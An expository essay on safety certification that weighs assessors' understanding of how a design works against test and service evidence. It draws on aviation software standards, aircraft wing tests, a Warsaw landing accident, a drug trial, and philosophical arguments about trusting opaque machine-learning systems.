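# Certifying engineered designs by understanding how they work or by evidence of how they behave

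## What certification asks for and the kinds of evidence it accepts

Certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or someone acting for it, that a design meets its safety requirements. Airliners need it before they carry passengers, and medicines, reactor protection systems and, in some places, driverless cars need comparable approval before they go into use. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, submits evidence for an assessor to judge. The assessor is a person or body that did not design the product and normally has far fewer people than the organisation that did.

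Civil aviation has written down its version of this arrangement in unusual detail. The authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on the main US safety rule for aircraft systems, the applicant works out how to show that a design complies, and the FAA then decides whether to find that it does. The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that the European team assessing the Airbus A380, the largest airliner in the world when it entered service, had 42 specialists, who held more than 800 meetings, worked through more than 1,500 documents and took part in several hundred hours of test flying. Each specialist could still know only part of the aircraft, so when people speak of assessors "understanding" an airliner, they mean that a group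 understands it, part by part.

### How safe is safe enough

Aviation authorities express "safe enough" partly as a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. For equipment that mostly stands idle, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, engineers instead use the probability that it fails when called on. In aviation, the permitted rate depends on the failure's effects. The applicant lists every failure condition, a state of the aircraft that one or more failures or errors could cause, and places each in one of five classes. Each class has a maximum probability and a design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the equipment and software involved.

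| Severity class | Effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
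| Minor | Slight loss of margin or slight extra work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | none | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure has a humble origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in aircraft systems. That left one per ten million hours for all system faults together. Checking the sum over every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

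10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours in 1982 and has kept it, reasoning that aircraft approved under it have proved acceptably safe in service. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year for 25 years, accumulates 100 million hours. In that time, a failure condition at the limit would occur an expected 0.1 times. This fits the FAA's verbal definition, which describes a condition that nobody anticipates on any aircraft of the type.

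The FAA does not rely on the 10⁻⁹ ceiling alone. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the applicant calculates it to be, so designers must provide backups and keep them independent of one another. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it accepts a result within a factor of three of the ceiling. It presents the figures as aids to engineering judgment, for hazards that are "statistically controllable".

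That phrase covers a stuck valve or a burned-out circuit, because engineers can measure how often such parts fail. It fits design mistakes less well. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, which stops a part from working as intended, from an error, such as a wrong requirement or a coding mistake. Applicants address errors through development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct them, in proportion to the harm they could do.

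The assurance levels turn that proportion into tasks. In DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software that US and European authorities recognise, level C requires tests that execute every statement in the program. Level B also requires tests that drive every decision in the code to each of its outcomes, and level A adds tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level E has no objectives. The standard doesn't give a failure rate for software at any level. An applicant who reaches level A has shown a great deal of care, but the conclusion that catastrophic failures will be rarer than one in a billion hours is a judgment by the profession that isn't based on measurement.

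### Three kinds of evidence, and the argument that joins them

The FAA accepts design reviews, analyses, ground tests, flight tests, simulator tests, service history and development assurance as methods of showing compliance. These methods fall into three kinds.

**Mechanistic evidence** explains how a design works inside, and so why it should behave as it does. Examples are a stress calculation for a beam and a fault tree, which is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to every combination of broken parts that could cause it. **Behavioural evidence** comes from tests, trials and operation, and shows what a design does, whatever its inner workings. **Process evidence** shows that people specified, built and checked the design with the prescribed care. Most of what an applicant produces for a DAL is process evidence, although the tests included in it also provide behavioural evidence.

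Each kind of evidence has a weakness. An analysis can leave out something important, a test covers only the conditions someone thought to apply, and a careful process can faithfully implement the wrong specification, the written statement of what the system must do. Assessors therefore combine them. One way to do so explicitly is a safety case, a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks an overall claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can find the weak step. British regulators have required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s. US aircraft rules work requirement by requirement, but an applicant must still produce a system safety assessment, which closely resembles a safety case. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes it as a structured process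 for identifying the risks in a design and showing that its systems meet the safety requirements.

### A wing

An aircraft wing is a simple example of the mixture. Designers first establish the limit load, the greatest load expected in service. The wing must carry this load without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times this load, called the ultimate load, without failing.

Loading a wing to the target would be the most direct proof, but the requirement applies to every critical combination of loads, a test to ultimate load often leaves the specimen permanently bent, and specimens are few. The US rule on proof of structure, 14 CFR 25.307, therefore allows analysis instead of a test if the structure is of a kind "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Otherwise, the applicant must test.

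The condition makes the value of mechanistic evidence depend on a behavioural record. FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) applies it by sorting structures by how similar they are to ones engineers have already tested. For a wing nearly identical to a proven one, analysis backed by the old tests may be enough. A wing similar to earlier ones needs some additional testing, and a new kind of structure normally needs new strength tests to limit and ultimate load. Computer models of complex modern structures count as reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them. An applicant may also rely on tests alone, but if the part's load has no alternative path, the test loads must be increased, typically by 15 percent for metal, because a single specimen might be made of better material than the next one.

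In February 2006, Airbus engineers in Toulouse were bending the wings of an A380 test airframe upward when one ruptured between the two engines. They had raised the wingtip 24.3 feet (7.4 metres). *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (Associated Press, 2006) reports that the load was 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3 percent short of the 1.5 required for certification.

Judged only by its behaviour, the wing had failed its test, and Airbus would have to strengthen it and break another. Airbus argued that a second test was unnecessary. Its computer model had estimated the point of failure to within 3 percent, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). The company's calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load", as the Airbus executive Alain Garcia put it in a remark that HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) repeated from *Flight International*.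 The rupture was therefore close to what the engineers' model implied, and they could use it to correct the model. *Flight International* reported that March that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, had told reporters the test "will not be redone". Airbus began reinforcing wings it had already built and changed the parts for later ones. The strips and bolts weighed 30 kilograms per aircraft, according to a *Flight International* report preserved in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*. Kingsley-Jones, writing in the same magazine, quoted Airbus's head of A380 wing engineering as saying that EASA had gone through the company's analysis and approved its approach, but had not yet approved the interim modifications.

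EASA issued the type certificate in December 2006, and the FAA validated it at the same time. The finding appears to have rested on analysis for the last 3.3 percent of ultimate load, because the wing Airbus broke in the test did not have the later strengthening. The FAA later set out the principle behind such a decision in its guidance on structures. When a specimen breaks below ultimate load, the need for further testing depends on how well engineers understand the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis.

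Boeing had no such option three years later. In May 2009 its engineers were loading the wings of a 787, whose main structure is carbon fibre, when layers of the material began to separate where the wing meets the body, just above limit load. The company's models had not predicted this, according to a 2026 retrospective in Aerospace Testing International. Boeing redesigned the join, fitted reinforcements at 34 places, and repeated the test to limit load that November. The aircraft passed the ultimate-load test, at 150 percent of limit load, in March 2010. The two cases differ in severity, and the 787 still had to undergo an ultimate-load test regardless. Even so, the contrast fits the principle well, because Airbus could explain its broken wing using a model that had nearly predicted the break, while Boeing's models had failed to predict the separation.

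These stories also depend on process evidence, though it is less visible. A test of one airframe is evidence about the next only if the factory makes both to the same drawings, from the same material, and with the same skill. Boeing blamed manufacturing for the separated layers, while insiders blamed the design. The disagreement mattered because a manufacturing fault would not have discredited the analysis.

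### Where the mixture comes under strain

Wings are manageable to certify largely because strength varies smoothly with load. A wing that holds at 1.45 times limit load will also hold at 1.3, so engineers can allow for what they don't know by adding a safety margin. When a wing fell short of the required strength, Airbus reinforced it with 30 kilograms of metal.

Software has no such margin. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of one wrong comparison, and there is no way to make it 50 percent stronger than it needs to be. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all their states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Ordinary testing cannot come near a billion failure-free hours. Certification therefore relies heavily on evidence of how the software was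 developed. A reviewer can still trace a line of code to the requirement it serves and ask the programmer why it is there.

In a learned component such as a neural network, the behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights that a training program has adjusted to fit examples, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement. Measures of how thoroughly the code has been tested also lose their meaning. The code that runs a simple network is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, so a handful of inputs can execute every statement while testing almost none of the network's behaviour.

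Automatically generated designs raise a different difficulty. A program that searches thousands of candidate shapes or circuits for the one that scores best on a specification records no reasons for its choice, which may be very different from anything in service. If the product is a bracket, the laws of mechanics still apply and engineers can still test it to failure, so the assessor mainly loses the accumulated experience that rule 25.307 depends on. If the product is software or a control strategy, the assessor may also lose the explanation of how it works.

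Complexity alone does not prevent a system from being assessed. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be intricate, but its possible malfunctions are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning, and engineers can plan for all of these without following the code. This works because the system only advises pilots. It works less well the more a component controls, since a component that flies the aircraft can do harm in many more ways.

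The hard case is therefore an opaque design used where its errors could kill. A design is opaque when no available expert understands how it works well enough to predict its behaviour. Mechanistic evidence for such a design is missing or partial, and process evidence shows that the makers took care over something they cannot explain. Behavioural evidence remains, but without an account of how the design works, nobody can say with confidence which untested conditions resemble the tested ones.

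## The case for requiring assessors to understand the design

Certifying a design always requires extrapolating beyond the tests. An aircraft type, for example, will meet combinations of weather, weight, wear and pilot behaviour that no test programme covered, and the assessor has to decide beforehand whether it will cope with them. Some engineers and regulators hold that only an explanation of how the design works can justify that extrapolation.

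Assessors who understand a design can tell which untested conditions matter. Suppose a unit must switch on above 2,500 feet, but the programmer has written "at or above". If altitude is measured in whole feet, only a test at exactly 2,500 feet exposes the mistake. A tester who tries a thousand altitudes picked at random between 0 and 40,000 feet will miss it about 39 times out of 40. Someone who knows that the unit compares altitude with a threshold needs only three tests, just below the threshold, on it and just above it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by engineers from NASA, the FAA and industry, recommends those three tests.

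An account of how a design works also shows when a test result will apply to something nobody tested. Airbus relied on such an account when it applied the result from one broken A380 wing to a strengthened one. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of a swatch of cloth, which customers know is a sample of the fabric's colour and texture but not of its size. Likewise, a test result is a sample of only some features of a design, and identifying those features takes some understanding of how the design works.

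Understanding a design lets engineers find and remove the fault after a failure. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up violently off Western Australia when the unit that supplied its air and motion data malfunctioned. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, as Daniels recounts in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014). Investigators found that the software had started using readings from an accelerometer known to have failed, and the FAA ordered airlines to install a corrected version. Engineers can also change and retest a design they don't understand, but they would struggle to show that they had removed the cause.

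In *Understanding* (2026), Robin Bloomfield, a London professor who has worked on safety cases since the 1990s, generalises the British nuclear regulator's principle that decision-makers must understand the relevant risks well enough to make valid decisions and answer for the results. On this view, a safety case exists to demonstrate that understanding.

Bloomfield answers the objection that nobody understands a whole airliner by drawing on Elgin, who holds that understanding needs only models that are "true enough" for the purpose. An engineer who treats a wing as a simple beam leaves out nearly everything about it but can still predict where it will bend most. A model is good enough if a person can use it to explain, predict and act.

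Psychologists have found that people tend to think they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it step by step, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth. Bloomfield fears that reviewers will think they understand a system because its documents are familiar or fluent, especially as software begins to write the documents. A regime that requires understanding therefore needs a procedure that makes people explain in detail how the design works, and civil aviation has the most developed one.

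### From the aircraft down to its parts

The procedure starts with SAE's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), known as ARP4754A. SAE is an engineering society whose committees write many of aviation's technical documents, and it has since issued revision B of the guidelines. They cover how an applicant turns the needs of a whole aircraft into requirements for its systems and then for each item (a single piece of hardware or software).

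Ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the top of the wing after touchdown, make a simplified example. They destroy the wing's lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. The applicant starts from a function of the whole aircraft, slowing down on the runway, and works out how it could go wrong, using methods from a companion document, ARP4761. If the spoilers stay shut, the landing run is longer, but if they open in flight, the aircraft could crash. This supports a remark in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) that a function that does the wrong thing is often more dangerous than one that does nothing.

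The safety assessment then shapes the design. The applicant requires that the spoilers open only when the crew has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. No sensor detects "on the ground" directly, so engineers pass a more detailed requirement down to the item that reads the sensors. That item must treat the aircraft as landed if its weight rests on both main landing legs or if its wheels are spinning fast. New parts bring new hazards, such as a sensor that sticks, and engineers add these to the assessment. At each level the applicant has to show that the requirements are right (validation) and that the design meets them (verification).

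The subdivision stops at the level of the single item. Below that level, Rushby explains, engineers set the item's requirements and demand that it meet them correctly, but no longer analyse its inside for safety. Software lies below that level. In a later set of slides, Rushby suggested that the level should perhaps move as more of an aircraft's design goes into software, but noted that it had not yet moved.

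### From requirement to line of code

DO-178C applies from that line onward. RTCA, a US industry body, published it in December 2011 with supplements on newer techniques. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the standard made only modest changes to the core of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, on which most of the research has been done.

Developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, and then into code. They record the links between each level and the next in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links down to check that developers haven't missed a requirement, or up from a line of code to learn what it is for. A line that traces to no requirement is suspect. (Learned components have no such chain.) Some requirements arise only during the design, such as a limit on how long the program may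 wait for a sensor. These don't trace to any higher-level requirement, so developers must send them to the people who do the safety assessment.

DO-178B listed 28 objectives for level D software, 57 for level C, 65 for level B and 66 for level A, and at each level people independent of the development team had to carry out some of them. In the United States, when Rushby wrote, much of the oversight fell to designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA approves but the applicant employs. They review a project at set stages while it is under way. Rushby concedes that this arrangement can look like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that these engineers know their system more intimately than an outsider could, and that there are more of them than the FAA could supply.

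Developers must write their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Tests written from the code do not count, because their writers tend to take the program's output as correct, and because such tests cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer overlooked.

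### Four tests out of eight

The level A requirement, that tests show each condition changing the outcome while the others stay fixed, is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The spoiler rule is a decision with three conditions:

- A: the crew has armed the spoilers.
- B: weight rests on both main landing legs.
- C: the wheels are spinning fast.

The spoilers should open when "A and (B or C)" is true. Three conditions, each true or false, make eight combinations.

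| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers open? | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes | |
| 2 | true | true | false | yes | ✓ |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes | ✓ |
| 4 | true | false | false | no | ✓ |
| 5 | false | true | true | no | |
| 6 | false | true | false | no | ✓ |
| 7 | false | false | true | no | |
| 8 | false | false | false | no | |

Tests 2 and 6 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 4 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. These four tests are therefore enough to show that each condition has an independent effect. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

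MC/DC's saving in tests matters because decisions in real software can have many conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne units, most had a single condition but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests.

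Tests 2 and 6 alone would satisfy level B, but a program that ignored the wheel-speed sensor would pass both. The MC/DC set catches this mistake at test 3. It also catches an "and" typed in place of an "or", or the reverse.

MC/DC does not catch every error. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", so that spinning wheels open the spoilers whether or not the crew has armed them. Tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 satisfy MC/DC, but all still give the right answer. Replacing test 6 with test 7 also satisfies MC/DC and exposes the error. MC/DC provides no basis for choosing between the sets, but a tester who thinks about aircraft has a reason to include test 7. It describes an aircraft that has just taken off, with no weight on its legs and its wheels still turning, when opening the spoilers could cause a crash.

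Coverage also does not reveal wrong numbers. Testing the altitude unit at 25 feet and at 32,000 feet satisfies MC/DC, and would still satisfy it if the programmer had set the threshold at 10,000 feet instead of 2,500.

### How much understanding the method demands

Besides making testing thorough, MC/DC forces someone to write down what each branch of the code is for, and it exposes code that no requirement explains. It has these effects since, as Rushby points out, tests derived from the requirements can reach every branch only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. An applicant who replaced MC/DC with another kind of thorough testing might lose both benefits without noticing, because the standard does not state the purpose of most of its objectives.

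Much of the rest is process evidence, such as plans, reviews, records and version control. An assessor could confirm that an applicant had met all the objectives without being able to explain what makes the spoilers open. Rushby similarly criticizes standards in general for leaving unstated the argument that connects the evidence to safety, so an assessor may not notice when a standard fits a particular system badly. The developers and the representatives who work beside them have most of the understanding that DO-178C produces, and the authority relies on it secondhand.

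The understanding DO-178C requires is also limited, because the standard aims to show that software meets its requirements, and software can do so and still be dangerous. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in rain, touching down on one main leg first. Its spoiler logic resembled the rule above and would have passed all four tests in the table. Weight was not yet on both legs and the wheels were skidding on water instead of spinning up, so the spoilers stayed shut for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Daniels cites the accident as one of many in which software correctly carried out requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

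Rushby concluded from incident reports, and from what engineers told him informally, that essentially all flight software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. He places the weak point at the handover from ARP4754A to DO-178B, where system requirements become software requirements. The most detailed scrutiny goes to the next step, from requirements to code, which may well be why he found no failures from programming errors. But the accidents come from the earlier step, where someone has to anticipate conditions such as a landing on a wet runway with one main landing gear touching down before the other.

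Bloomfield proposes assessing people's understanding directly. An applicant would supply an "Understanding Basis", a structured argument that the people involved understand enough for the decision at hand, and each decision-maker would write a personal statement of what they understand and what doubts remain. Reviewers might be given plausible but flawed documents to see whether they spot the flaw, or be asked to defend the argument without help from software. Bloomfield describes the proposal as work in progress, with trials to follow. It addresses the worry about illusory understanding more directly than DO-178C does, but it adds more paperwork, which may itself become routine.

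### Whether anyone knows that it works

Each assurance level has a permitted failure rate, but its objectives concern correctness. Rushby (2009) notes in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that moving from level C to level B adds eight objectives and moving from B to A adds only MC/DC, yet the permitted rate falls a hundredfold each time. Nobody has measured whether the extra work makes failures rarer, or by how much.

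Data that could help are scarce. Daniels knew of no public figures on the defects left in software at any level. He cites one comparison, by Andy German, who reported on static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport. The analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. This is thin evidence, from one aircraft type and a technique that detects only some kinds of mistake, but it counts against the view that level A software is much better than level B. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explains why simply counting faults will not settle the matter. Developers of safety-critical software aim for a quality at which late checks find no faults and operation brings no failures, so if they succeed there is nothing to count.

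Defenders of the method reply by pointing to its record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error, at least among airlines operating to North American or western European standards. In 2014 Daniels wrote that no airliner had been lost in passenger service to a software failure, with more than 22,000 certified jets flying. Software had also prevented deaths through terrain warning systems, which had largely ended accidents in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents used to cause half of all aviation fatalities. Rushby and Daniels both wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software played a part.

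Even on the earlier record, Rushby doubted that level A achieves a rate of one failure per billion hours. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, on systems that had operated for far fewer than a billion hours. He estimated the true rate for recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, object to inferring that a standard makes software safe because companies that follow it build safe software. Those companies may do both because they are careful. Several participants in a 2014 workshop that the two NASA researchers organised thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured the correlation between conformity and safety, and doing so would be hard because accidents are rare, versions of the standard have changed,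 and some assessors are said to be more lenient than others.

Rushby attributes the good record partly to the standard, because its prescriptions come from experience and people apply them diligently. But he also lists other conditions. Investigators study every accident impartially, and the lessons pass into later rules. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. Few companies make their systems, most of these companies have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus have worked closely with their suppliers. Developers also do an enormous amount of testing on aircraft software in the complete system, for which DO-178B gives no credit.

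Some of these conditions amount to understanding, held by people who have worked on similar systems for decades. Others are really behavioural evidence, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the safety came from understanding the design. The record does suggest that the regime could weaken while the paperwork stayed the same. Rushby was already worried in 2011 about work going to contractors with no tradition of safety, whose representatives were outside consultants with less feel for the system. In earlier slides, Rushby had judged that prescribed processes work well in fields that are stable or change slowly, but less well for novel problems.

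Daniels warns that the industry could drop an objective that matters, because people who want to cut costs argue that some are unnecessary and nobody knows which ones are. He suggests an experiment in which one team would check some existing open-source software to level D, another would take it through levels C, B and A in turn, and researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent.

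### Three overarching properties

The FAA tried another way of finding out what matters. At a workshop in December 2015 it began an effort to reduce the long lists of objectives to a few properties that any approvable product must have. The working group settled on three, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains:

- Intent: the recorded requirements correctly and completely capture what the product should do, including whatever the safety assessment calls for.
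- Correctness: the product does what those requirements say, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is needed partly because manufacturers reuse components that do more than the new product requires. Separating Intent from Correctness makes the Warsaw problem easy to see, since the spoiler logic had Correctness but lacked Intent.

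Holloway explains the approach with an imaginary oracle named Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn confirmed that a product had all three properties, an authority could approve it without knowing how it was built or what the properties meant. Real assessors have no such oracle and must judge from evidence. Holloway says they will need insight into how developers built the product, at least until the state of the art changes substantially. On this account, understanding substitutes for the oracle, so anyone who proposes to do without it has to name a better substitute.

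The group assumes, but has not proved, that the three properties are sufficient. Since 2016 its members have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and should still be rejected, and by 2019 nobody had done so. Holloway adds that no one has ever shown that the existing standards are sufficient either. The new route would supplement those standards, and an applicant could even propose following DO-178C to show that its product has the properties.

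Stating the properties has proved easier than checking that a product has them. The group spent 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for assessors, but European case studies found the criteria deficient. The group then turned to requiring an explicit argument from each applicant, much like a safety case. A timeline from NASA (2022) shows case studies and pilot projects from 2020 to 2022, with use of such arguments to follow.

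That change would require more of assessors. Under DO-178C they work through a list, but they would instead have to judge whether an argument is convincing, which Holloway warns takes training and experience. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) sketched studies to test the common claim that less prescriptive standards need more competent regulators. If the claim is right, dropping the list removes a safeguard for authorities whose staff can't follow the design or judge an argument about it.

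## The case for accepting tests and experience in place of understanding

Drug regulators routinely approve medicines even when nobody can explain how they work. Since 1962, US law has required manufacturers to prove through controlled studies that a medicine works, but not to know how. The usual proof is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance either to the drug or to a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy treatment), so that on average the groups differ only in what they took. If the drug group then does better by more than luck would explain, researchers can conclude that the drug caused the difference without knowing the chemistry involved.

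The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and psychiatrists still prescribe it to steady patients' moods without being sure how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, before the US required approval for new drugs, and doctors used it for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain.

Some philosophers and engineers think that assessors can judge an opaque design, such as a neural network, as regulators judge the drug lithium, by what it does in well-run tests and in use. Within the limits of that evidence, they see the lack of an explanation of how the design works as no reason to refuse approval.

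### Where theory is a poor guide

The philosopher Alex London made this argument in 2019 about machine-learning systems that diagnose disease or predict how patients will fare. He starts from Aristotle's remark that people with long experience and no theory often get better results than people with theory alone. A healer who knows from experience that chicken keeps people healthy can help a patient, but a theorist who knows only that lean meat is healthy, and not which meats are lean, cannot. The ideal expert has both theory and experience, and London thinks structural engineers come close because they can calculate how a bridge will carry its load and explain each choice to the people who will use it.

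Medicine is further from that ideal. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer early because more of those taking the supplements developed the disease, and more died, than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the large final trials fail there.

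London concludes that in such a field a careful test is better evidence than a good explanation. He adds that doctors' own reasoning is less open to inspection than critics of machine learning suppose. A doctor whose patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials falls back on associations built up over a career. An equally qualified colleague may not share those associations, and neither doctor could fully explain their own. With a computer system, researchers can at least run it on thousands of past cases, count its mistakes and improve it. If an opaque system misses fewer cancers than a simple one, a hospital that chooses the simple one needs a reason that outweighs the additional missed cancers.

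Critics often answer with a case about pneumonia. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that in the data people with asthma appeared less likely to die than others. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who could go home might have sent away the patients in most danger. The researchers therefore set aside their most accurate model, a neural network, for one they could read and correct. London replies that the data supported correct predictions of who dies under current practice, and that the danger lay in using it to predict who would die without treatment. He would prevent this by confining each system to the task on which someone has tested it. His reply is fair, but it does not address how the problem was found, which was by someone reading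 a model that consisted of plainly worded rules.

London would have regulators approve a system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would first have to test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, look for conditions in which its accuracy drops sharply, and compare it with existing care in trials that follow patients forward in time. Audits would continue after approval.

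Taken strictly, the argument does not justify skipping stress calculations for an aircraft, because London counts structures among the things people understand. It applies to engineering only where engineers lack causal knowledge, as with a large neural network.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A well-known case of a plausible mechanism misleading experts comes from the treatment of heart attacks. Many survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors often treated these patients with drugs that suppress the extra beats, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The doctors reasoned that many sudden deaths come from a disordered heart rhythm and that extra beats are a warning of that disorder, so drugs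 that remove the extra beats should save lives.

The trial tested the last step. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, randomisation began in June 1987 at 27 centres. The investigators recruited survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first took one or more of three drugs openly while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat, and only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed went on to be randomised. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified by the end of March 1989. The investigators then assigned these patients at random to an active drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which. By the monitor's measure, the treatment had therefore already worked in every patient compared.

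In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The final count covered 1,498 patients, whom doctors had followed for ten months on average. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
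|---|---|---|
| Disordered heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

If the drugs had made no difference to deaths from disordered rhythm, a gap as wide as 43 to 16 would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. The drugs had caused the kind of death that doctors prescribed them to prevent. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moyé called the result especially surprising because these patients had faced only a moderate risk of such a death. The investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early too because of excess deaths.

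Patients on the drugs fainted, had further heart attacks and developed heart failure about as often as patients on placebo, so these non-fatal events gave no warning of the extra deaths. Echt and her colleagues could not explain those deaths, but they still advised against giving either drug to such patients. Few people would want them to have waited until they understood the mechanism.

This is strong evidence against accepting a good explanation in place of a test, but weaker evidence for tests in general. The drugs had passed a test on every patient in the trial, but the test measured the wrong thing. Experience had not exposed the harm either, because heart patients often die. Without a control group, a doctor who lost one in twelve patients on the drug could not know that only one in 29 would have died on placebo. Engineers who appeal to years of operation seldom have a control group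 either, but a crashed aircraft is harder to mistake for the normal course of events than a heart patient's death.

Before the trial, the doctors had an account of the heart that let them explain, predict and act, which is roughly what Bloomfield asks of a model that is "true enough". Only the trial could show that the account was false. Those who want assessors to understand a design can object that the doctors never understood the heart and had only a correlation and a guess about what explained it, but that is clear only in hindsight.

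### Trusting a process because it is reliable

A broader theory stands behind London's position. Reliabilism, in the theory of knowledge, holds that a person is justified in a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trusted their eyesight long before anyone understood optics. Two philosophers, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the idea to medical software. They imagine a program, "dose-AI", that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. Hospital staff may believe its answers, they argue, if the program is a reliable process, even when nobody could follow its calculations. Their formal statement compares two probabilities:

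P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given that earlier successes were luck).

Telling a reliable process from a lucky one is difficult, so Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators from earlier work on computer simulation. Developers can compare a program's output with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects real features of the problem or only a quirk of the model. They can look at how similar programs have performed in the past, including their failures, and they can ask experts to judge the results. Most of this is evidence of how the program behaves. The experts need to understand cancer and chemotherapy, but not the program.

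Durán and Jongsma also criticize the usual remedy for opacity, which is to add a second program that displays the reasons for the first one's answers, perhaps as a heat map over an X-ray. A doctor who relies on the heat map has to trust that it is faithful, and the program that draws it may be as hard to inspect as the one it explains. This objection applies to explanations added afterwards, but not to designs that people could follow from the start, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Durán and Jongsma still propose transparency as a further indicator of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust in an algorithm does not require it.

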